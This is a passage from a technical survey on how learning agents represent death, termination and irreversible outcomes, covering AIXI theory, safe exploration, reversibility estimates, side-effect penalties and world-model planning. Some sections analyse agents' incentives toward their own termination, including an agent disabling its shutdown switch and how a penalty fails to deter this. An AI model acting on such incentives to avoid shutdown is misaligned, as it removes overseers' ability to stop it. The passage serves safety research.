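Prediction errors past the end matter more in games that award points along the way, because the search adds the predicted rewards on each path to the value at the end of it. If a programmer follows the pseudocode and sets no reward target past the end, training won't correct the model when it predicts more points after the player's death. Ten imagined steps at half a point each would make a fatal move look almost 5 points better than it is.

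The outcome alone also doesn't distinguish a lost game from a finished one. A Gomoku player facing a row of four stones with both ends open can block only one end and, unless they can win immediately, has passed the point of no return. The value is −1 then and still −1 after the opponent places the fifth stone. This makes no difference to a program that only has to choose moves, but it would matter to a system that should use the remaining time to warn an operator or limit the damage.

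A program can represent endings perfectly and still give no weight to when they come. AlphaZero's simulator detects every finished game, but its objective has no discounting, so a win now and a win in twenty moves are both worth 1.

Outside games, a recorded ending may not be final. Suppose a robot's training episodes end when it places the last block on a tower, and the training program treats that state as absorbing. The model then learns that every later movement has the same value. This is true in Gomoku, where a five in a row completed after the game has ended doesn't count. But if the robot's controller keeps running after the last block is in place, the model assigns the same value to knocking the tower over as to holding still.

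## AIXI: death as missing probability

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, in 2000. The definition doesn't explicitly include endings, but the probabilities it uses can add up to less than 1, and some theorists interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Because the definition is exact, they can prove how such an agent would behave towards its own death.

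### An agent that considers every computable world

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which is an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The starting weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI updates the weights with every percept and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all the environments.

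*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average under these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no computer can run AIXI. If a program could calculate AIXI's choices, an environment could use that program to predict each choice and withhold reward until AIXI did something else. AIXI would learn to predict this environment perfectly but never receive a reward, even though a single deviation would have earned one, which contradicts AIXI's definition.

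Some of the programs that AIXI considers get stuck and never produce the next percept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI has to include these programs because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's predictions therefore form a *semimeasure*, a set of probabilities that may sum to less than 1. For example, if a model gives one percept a 60% chance, another 30%, and all others zero, the remaining 10% belongs to no percept.

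### Two encodings of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that 10% as the chance that the agent dies at this step. In general, the chance of death after a history h and an action a is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν(e | h, a) is the model's probability for the percept e, and the sum covers all percepts. By death they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. This fits the formal definition of an agent as a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. Without a new percept the rule has no input, so the interaction stops.

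A designer could instead represent death as an absorbing state. Martin and colleagues add one extra percept with a fixed reward. Its probability is the amount by which the other percepts' probabilities fall short of 1, so the total is 1 again. Once this percept occurs, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that every policy has the same value whether death is encoded as missing probability or as an absorbing state with reward 0. A policy's value is the sum, over all future steps, of each possible reward multiplied by its discount and its probability. Rewards the agent receives while alive have the same probabilities in both encodings. Rewards after death appear only in the absorbing-state encoding, and they are all 0, so the totals match.

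An agent that maximizes value therefore behaves the same way under either encoding. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. A designer who found no concept of death in such an agent could wrongly conclude that it was indifferent to dying.

### The hidden reward of zero

The proof also exposes the assumption that the reward after death is 0 forever, which no designer chose. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. For example, if an agent can either end now or continue for ten more steps at 0.5 each, without discounting, it gets 0 by ending and 5 by continuing.

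| Rewards | Carry on for ten steps | End now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | Carry on |
| 1 subtracted from every reward while alive | −5 | 0 | End now |
| 1 subtracted from the death state's reward as well | −5 | −10 | Carry on |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't affect behaviour, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. But when death is represented as missing probability, subtracting 10 lowers every reward the agent receives while alive and leaves the value of being dead unchanged. To avoid this, a designer has to add an explicit death state and subtract the same amount from its reward.

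Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one available action has a value other than 0, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Neither theorem covers a mere risk of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves at each later step. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the risky action gave 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and an agent with only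 positive rewards would accept even odds of death at every step.

The result also depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever, with no further reward. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the 1. An agent that follows AIXI's older definition takes the tiny reward, because it counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Both agents predict the ending correctly, and they differ only in whether they count a reward that is followed by death.

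Martin and colleagues suggest using the hidden zero as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, and the designer would not have to specify a trigger. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a danger and that giving it a safe way to end is a hard design problem. (A later case covers how language models respond to being shut down.)

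### Whether the missing probability means death

Missing probability has interpretations other than death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes an agent that fails to act from a world that ends, although the agent "dies" in both cases. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter call the use of semimeasures mainly a technical trick and write that "nothing hinges on the interpretation".

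Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that gets stuck stops making predictions, but that may have nothing to do with whether the agent is likely to die. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst case is 0 forever, which gives the same value as the death interpretation. But in their example the lowest reward is 1. Assuming a reward of 1 per step in place of death raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3, so it beats the safe one. In the ten-step example, suppose the original rewards could range from 0 to 1. After the subtraction, the worst case is −1 per step, or −10 in total, and the agent prefers to carry on. The suicidal behaviour therefore depends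 on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, so their alternative also depends on a choice.

### Why survivors become confident

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, and its experience contains only the steps it survived. For any risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe version that spreads the missing probability over the percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a risk, it shifts weight from the risky version to the safe one.

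Suppose the true chance of death is 10% per step, and an agent starts with equal weight on the risky environment and its twin. It initially estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. The estimate falls to 2.6% after surviving ten steps and to 0.05% after fifty. About one agent in 200 survives fifty steps in the risky environment, and each survivor is almost certain that it is safe.

In any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death along its actual path approaches zero, whatever the true risk. Only the agent's own death could provide evidence that the environment is risky, and the agent can't learn from it. AIXI reasons correctly from the evidence it has. If half of all such environments were safe, more than 99% of the agents that survived fifty steps would be in a safe one. But this reasoning doesn't protect an agent in a risky environment.

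The agent's estimate of the probability of death can remain high for actions it has not taken, because it grows more confident only about the risks it takes. In another example from Martin and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. It never jumps, and as long as it stays put, the risky environment and its safe twin predict the same percepts. Their relative weights never change, so the agent continues to expect that a jump could kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

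An unfounded expectation of disaster can last for the same reason. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct starting weights under which AIXI expects "hell", a reward of 0 forever, if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The hell environment matches ordinary predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. The weights can be set so that AIXI expects any departure to be worth less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, even if a harmless alternative would yield far more reward.

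### Exploring a world with traps

More exploration would correct such a fear, but it can also kill the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

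"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get near-maximal rewards forever. It then proves that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause it or lose access to it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction.

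The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out a world in which trying something once more brings maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, it has to keep trying everything. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%. Even if it estimates the danger accurately each time, it takes the risk because it is required to be optimal in every possible world.

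AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability that this change never happens. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is about 1%, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The researchers consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point, given what happens to agents that never stop.

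*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the underlying difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result without a further assumption or source of information. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly argues that trial and error works only under the assumption that catastrophe is impossible.

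### Asking a mentor

An agent could get information from a mentor, such as a person who knows the task. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

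They tested a simplified version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof covers only exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing a reward if its model generalized badly.

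Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining risk. Their agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better. They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never itself cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designer can't define the event precisely. The guarantee suits an agent's own destruction, which is always unprecedented in its experience.

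In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a character called Xia proposes reducing AIXI's reward whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as a volcano. The agent would then avoid the danger without having to understand death. But the designer would have to anticipate every danger, which Cohen and Hutter consider infeasible in complex environments.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into hell no longer counts as successful. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. Both the shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, at a rate of roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants,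 a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which no one has for realistic tasks. (The next case covers agents that explore only where they can find a way back.)

### What does not carry over to real agents

Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from AIXI. Some probability is missing in AIXI because AIXI has to include programs that get stuck. DreamerV3's continue predictor instead gives the ending an explicit probability, which a designer can inspect, test against recorded endings and correct.

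The hidden zero carries over to any program that sets the value after termination to 0. The robot in the Dreamer case, which sought out its supervisor when each step gave a reward of −1, is a practical counterpart to the suicidal theorem. But the designer of such a program can replace the 0 with another number.

The theorem about growing confidence requires AIXI's particular starting weights, and it describes an agent with a single life. DreamerV3 can learn the true risk from its many recorded deaths. The problem returns if the records omit the failures. A world model trained only on logs from delivery robots that came back would learn that every route in the logs was safe, including those on which other robots were lost.

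## Learning from the order of events which steps cannot be undone

An agent without a mentor can avoid many traps by going only where it can find a way back. To do so, it needs to estimate which steps are reversible, which it can do from the order of events in its own records. For example, broken vases appear after intact ones and almost never before them.

### Staying within reach of home

Most exploration methods assume that an environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Every mistake is then repairable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems violate this assumption, since a robot helicopter can't recover on its own after a crash. They require instead that if an operator recalled the agent at a random time T, it would get home with probability at least δ:

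E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes, and π_r is a return policy. The average covers chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and the agent must use the same return policy in all of those worlds. Suppose the way home starts on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home exists in each world, but the agent doesn't know which way to turn, so the trip is unsafe.

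Averaging the possible worlds into one model hides this kind of danger. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the robot can climb back up a slope in only one of them. The averaged model gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, so it puts the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds at 99.9%. The true chance is 50%, however many times the robot tries.

Deciding whether a policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on the chance of return, which sometimes makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

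| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the averaged model did equally badly.

*Leave no Trace*, by Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, does not need the rough map that the rover started with. It trains two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting position. Before the robot carries out an action from the forward policy, the program checks the value that the reset policy assigns to that action. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. When the value falls below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes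 over.

In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of manual resets. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual number and earned a higher final reward.

The reset value measures what the robot can currently undo, so the robot is allowed into more states as the reset policy improves. The value may be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several value networks. A cautious designer can stop the robot when any one network's value falls below the threshold.

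The check also blocks useful irreversible steps. In one grid with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the robot away from the one it could not leave. This did no harm because the other goal was available. In the corridor, the same check would stop the robot at the one-way door.

### Which state comes later

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility without a reset policy or labels. They show a network two observations from the same recorded trajectory, in random order, and train it to predict which came later, using the recorded order as the correct answer. If the network is confident about the order of two states, the method treats the change between them as irreversible.

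The quantity that the network learns is called *precedence*:

ψ(s, s′) = E[#(s → s′)] / (E[#(s → s′)] + E[#(s′ → s)])

The count #(s → s′) is the number of pairs of moments in a trajectory where s comes first and s′ comes later, and E is the average over trajectories. If an action leads from s to s′, its reversibility score is ψ(s′, s), the share of pairs in which the agent was in s after being in s′. A score near 0.5 means the two states occur in either order about equally often, and a score of 0 means the agent never returns to s after being in s′ in the recorded trajectories.

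Suppose a robot moves around a vase and records ten trajectories of four moments each. At each moment, either the vase is intact and the robot is to its left or right, or the vase is broken.

| Trajectory | Number | Left before right | Right before left | Right before broken | Broken before right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left, right | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left, right, left | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
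| Left, right, broken, broken | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Walking from left to right scores 16/34, or 0.47, so the method treats it as reversible. Knocking the vase over from the right scores 0/4.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the score either as a penalty during training or as a filter that rejects any action that scores below a threshold. They tested both on Cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. An agent trained with no reward except the penalty learned to keep the pole up for all 200 steps of the standard task.

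The test of the filter extended the limit to 50,000 steps, and the policy chose at random among the actions that passed. With suitable thresholds, the pole stayed up for all 50,000 steps. The network had trained only on random play, in which the pole fell after 20 steps on average. Two standard learning algorithms, trained on the ordinary reward, reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

In a grid called Turf, stepping on grass ruins it permanently. An agent with a filter threshold of 0.2 learned to reach its goal without once stepping on the grass during training. However, the filter had learned from records of a random policy that did walk on the grass and ruin it. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and can get them stuck for good, adding the penalty enabled a standard agent to solve all 1,000 levels in the test set.

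Cartpole suits the method because failure is the only irreversible event. In the corridor, stepping onto the slope and stepping through the door both score 0. The goal always comes last, so it looks as irreversible as the pit, and the agent still needs a reward to tell them apart.

### Habits and repairs

Precedence depends as much on the behaviour in the records as on the world. If the robot crosses the room from left to right in every trajectory and then stays there, the crossing scores 0, although the robot could turn round at any time. Collecting more trajectories from the same policy doesn't correct the score. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this problem with policies that always visit one state before another.

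Random behaviour breaks such habits, but it rarely returns to an earlier state when returning takes many moves. If the way back requires five particular moves in order, with four options at each step, a random policy completes it about once in a thousand attempts. The score then stays close to 0 even for a step that a competent agent could easily reverse.

A repair in the records causes the opposite error. Suppose the owner glues the vase together in one of the two trajectories where it breaks, so the record reads left, right, broken, right. The score for knocking the vase over rises from 0 to 1/4, above the threshold used in Turf, so the filter would now allow that action. The count doesn't reflect who made the repair or what it cost.

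Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, discuss this problem with the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Their method learns a single number h for every state, chosen so that it rises as much as possible, on average, from each step to the next. A separate term in the training objective keeps the numbers from growing without limit. The agent then pays for each increase:

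adjusted reward = r − β max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

If the model were trained on a kintsugi workshop, where broken pottery is repaired, it could give *lower* numbers to states with more broken vases, and breaking one would carry no penalty. Rahaman and colleagues therefore train it on random actions, which are unlikely to repair anything. They admit that random actions explore a complex environment poorly.

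Unlike precedence, h measures the size of a change. Breaking a hundred vases raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one, while both have a precedence score of 0. But h assigns each state a single number, which can't represent every relation between states. With two vases in the room, breaking the left one and breaking the right one could give the same h, although no action leads from either result to the other. Rahaman and colleagues warn that equal values of h don't prove that a change is reversible.

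An estimate that ignores direction altogether is worse. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that a planner underestimates the cost of an irreversible outcome if it estimates that reaching one state from another takes as long as getting back. The next case describes this planner.

Habits matter less if a person supplies the labels. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, let an agent ask whether it could get back from states in its record. Once the agent has entered an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, until someone resets the environment. The agent can therefore find the moment it got stuck by binary search, which takes about 14 questions for 10,000 steps. It asks first about the middle of the record, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change.

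The agent trains a classifier on the answers and calls for a reset when the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck, whereas the robot in *Leave no Trace* calls for one only after it has failed to return. The agent with the classifier needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps on object-manipulation tasks, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. For software commands, a designer can sometimes write the labels in advance, as a later case on coding agents describes.

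Xie and colleagues also bound how much value the agent can lose through mistakes in the classifier:

loss ≤ 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest error in any state, R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a negligible ε, the bound is 20,000δ. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing once the error in a single state reaches half a percentage point. In practice, the agent did much better than this worst case. The method also assumes that the best policy never leaves the region from which it can return, and the one-way door violates this assumption.

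*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the precedence network with a table. For each state and action, the table records how often the agent came back to that state within K steps, and the method penalizes actions from which the agent rarely came back. If an action is much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back in the state it came from. In CliffWalking, a standard grid task, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%.

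Sorstkins and colleagues criticize the precedence network for overfitting to the agent's habits, but their table has a similar weakness, because a robot that never turns back records no returns, even where it could turn back. Their tests of individual components show that most of the improvement comes from the rollback, which requires a simulator or some other way to restore an earlier state.

The tasks also contain little irreversibility. In CliffWalking, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start, from where it can walk to the cliff again. In Taxi, the other test task, the agent loses points for an illegal pick-up, but nothing else changes. The results therefore show fewer heavily penalized mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a better test because it pairs each irreversible task with an otherwise identical reversible one, so a difference in performance reflects the irreversibility.

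### Reversibility inside the world model

A designer can also build an assumption about reversibility into the world model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to predict each step forwards and then retrace it. A small network proposes an action that would lead back, the model predicts the result, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the original latent state. This extracts more training signal from the same experience, but it fails for a simulated humanoid in mid-fall, because no action takes it back to where it was and training on such a step corrupts the latent states.

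Yu and colleagues exclude these steps by looking for sudden changes in the agent's estimated value. In the corridor, this would catch the step onto the slope, where the value drops from 8.1 to −8.1. It would probably miss the door, where the value rises only from 9 to 10, and the model would then learn that the robot can walk back through it. The test also depends on the critic, because the estimated value doesn't drop at the slope until the critic has learned that the slope is bad.

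Some researchers train models on video without recorded actions and check them with a *reversibility error*. The model assigns a code, a list of numbers, to the change from frame a to frame b and another to the change from b to a. The error is the size of the sum of the two codes, relative to the size of one of them:

error = ‖z_ba + z_ab‖ / ‖z_ab‖

If the codes cancel, the error is zero. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a low error doesn't show that a model captures how events unfold in time, although researchers have reported it as evidence of this. Suppose the encoder computes a number g for each frame and uses the difference as the code, so that z_ab = g(b) − g(a). Then z_ba = g(a) − g(b), and the sum is zero for any two frames, including two from unrelated videos. The error is also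 zero for frames from before and after a vase breaks, whether or not anyone can mend the vase.

Training pushes models towards codes of this form even when the training objective doesn't explicitly require it, because a model needs the difference between frames to reconstruct one from another. Some methods add consistency terms to the objective to lower such errors further. Wen and colleagues compared training with and without these terms on video from five sources, including kitchens and surgery. Measured from an untrained network, training without the terms achieved 83–97% of the error reduction achieved with them.

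They then replaced each frame's true successor with a different frame and retrained the models. A companion test checks whether the codes for two steps add up to the code for both steps together. On this test, the models with consistency terms still had a lower error after retraining than ordinary models trained on the real order. A designer who relied on these error scores could deploy a model that had learned nothing about which events follow which.

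Gunn Kim (2026), in *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models*, found that a model's weights can reflect the direction of time. Attention, the main operation in a transformer, scores how relevant one element is to another, and the score can change when the two swap places. Kim trained a small attention model on a point moving in two dimensions. The scores started out symmetric and became more asymmetric the more the point circulated in one direction.

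Kim measured how different the predicted motion would look if played backwards, a quantity physicists call entropy production. Making the trained model's scores symmetric again reduced it from 5.0 to 0.3, close to the 0.2 measured when there is no circulation. The altered model could no longer predict the rotation many steps ahead, but it was as good as before at predicting motion that settles to rest.

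This is evidence that a model can need a built-in asymmetry to predict motion with a direction. However, the motion of a point circling clockwise is irreversible only in the physicist's sense, because the point can still reach every place it has been. It is an open question whether attention in a large world model also encodes steps that allow no return.

### Penalizing lost options

Any score for reversibility treats a scratched table and a burnt house alike if nobody can repair either. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), instead measure how many other states an action puts out of reach. The reachability of state x from state s is

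R(s; x) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from s to x. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and an unreachable state has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

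Here |S| is the number of states. The baseline matters because people also do irreversible things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes a test in which sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the sushi away. If the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, the agent is not penalized when the person eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway.

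In another test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, so a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to that state can't distinguish them. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes more states unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

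*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then pursuing auxiliary goal i as well as possible, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes small grids where randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious, and it still did its task.

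*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a set of large, changing grids based on Conway's Game of Life. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, which matters when an agent could prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent will be switched off if it does nothing, so Q_i(s, ∅) is 1, and disabling the switch would raise the value to 10. The agent then receives a penalty of 9λ for disabling it. Relative reachability does not penalize this action, because disabling the switch only adds to the states the agent can reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly justifies penalizing the absolute change as a way to avoid rewarding an agent for preserving particular abilities.

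This protection works only if the agent's model predicts that the agent will be switched off if it does nothing. If the model fails to predict this, both values are 10 and disabling the switch carries no penalty. The error matters only if the agent has some other reason to touch the switch.

Critics can object that useful work often requires irreversible steps. In a version of Sokoban from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't finish without making permanent changes. The corridor is an even harder case for relative reachability, which penalizes the good exit into the lobby more than the fatal one onto the slope when reachable places are counted without discounting. The robot can reach all seven places from the right-hand cell, but only two from the lobby, a loss of 5/7, and three from the slope, a loss of 4/7.

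Defenders of the penalty can reply that it is only one term in the objective, so the robot still leaves by the door if the weight on the penalty is small. If the weight is above about 10.7, the robot stays in the corridor forever. The designer has to find a weight that permits the necessary changes and prevents the harmful ones, and for some tasks there may be no such weight.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits mistakes the agent can recover and learn from, but it offers little protection when the first mistake ends the run.

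## Contingent Latent Planning: how an averaged prediction hides an irreversible failure

LeWorldModel, a world model and planner for simulated robots, has no reward, no continuation predictor and no terminal states. It receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions that make the world match it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, by Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, shows how this planner fails irreversibly when outcomes depend on chance. Their fix, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), changes how the planner scores plans but leaves the world model unchanged.

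Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the model on recorded images and actions. An encoder turns each image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and a predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction, plus a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same numbers:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

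Here ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the actual one. To plan, the program samples 300 action sequences and rolls each one out. It scores each by the squared distance between its last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal picture. It then samples new sequences close to the 30 best and repeats. The agent executes the first part of the best plan, then plans again.

### The ice and the midpoint

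An agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a patch of ice or in 20 by walking around it, where each step is a chunk of five consecutive actions. Halfway across, the agent falls through the ice with probability 0.5 and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the 20-step detour is better.

The comparison depends on the chance of falling and the length of the episode. The crossing has the lower average when the chance of falling is below 25%. If the episode ended at step 25, the crossing would average 17.5 steps with a 50% chance of falling, which would still be the lower average. An agent that minimizes expected time treats a fall only as the loss of the steps left in the episode, whose length the experimenter chose.

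LeWorldModel can't make this comparison because its prediction doesn't represent the fall as a separate outcome. Suppose a single latent number is 1 if the agent is safely on its way and 0 if it has fallen, and both outcomes are equally likely. Predicting either 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.5, which matches neither outcome. In general, squared error is lowest at the mean of the possible outcomes. If the chance of falling in the next step is 2%, that mean is 0.98, almost the same as the value for a safe crossing.

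Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner cannot make up for this with any scoring rule or search budget. Consider a second world in which the crossing is always safe but passes through a state whose latent number really is 0.5. The model learns the same predictions in both worlds, so a planner that relies only on those predictions has to act the same way in both. Crossing loses 10 steps on average in the world with thin ice, and walking around loses 10 steps in the safe world.

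Contingent Latent Planning also looks for the error in trained models, using a simple classifier that labels a latent state as fallen or not. In recorded moments near a hazard, just before the agent fell, the classifier recognized the fall in the real next frame but labelled LeWorldModel's prediction as not fallen.

In an independent experiment, Huang (2026, *MDN-VJEPA*) trained a model to predict several distinct futures for a simulated robot that could pass an obstacle on either side. The robot collided in 55.6% of runs when the planner used only the average of those futures, but in 0.25% when it scored all of them using the same trained model. The separate predictions had captured the danger, and averaging removed that information. A model with one broad, blurred prediction avoided collisions entirely, but its routes were about 25% longer. Huang gave the models the robot's state directly,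 so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn such futures from images. Song, Xing and colleagues (2026, *Branch-JEPA*) note that most world models of LeWorldModel's type return only one next state.

### Why a symmetric distance undercharges a fall

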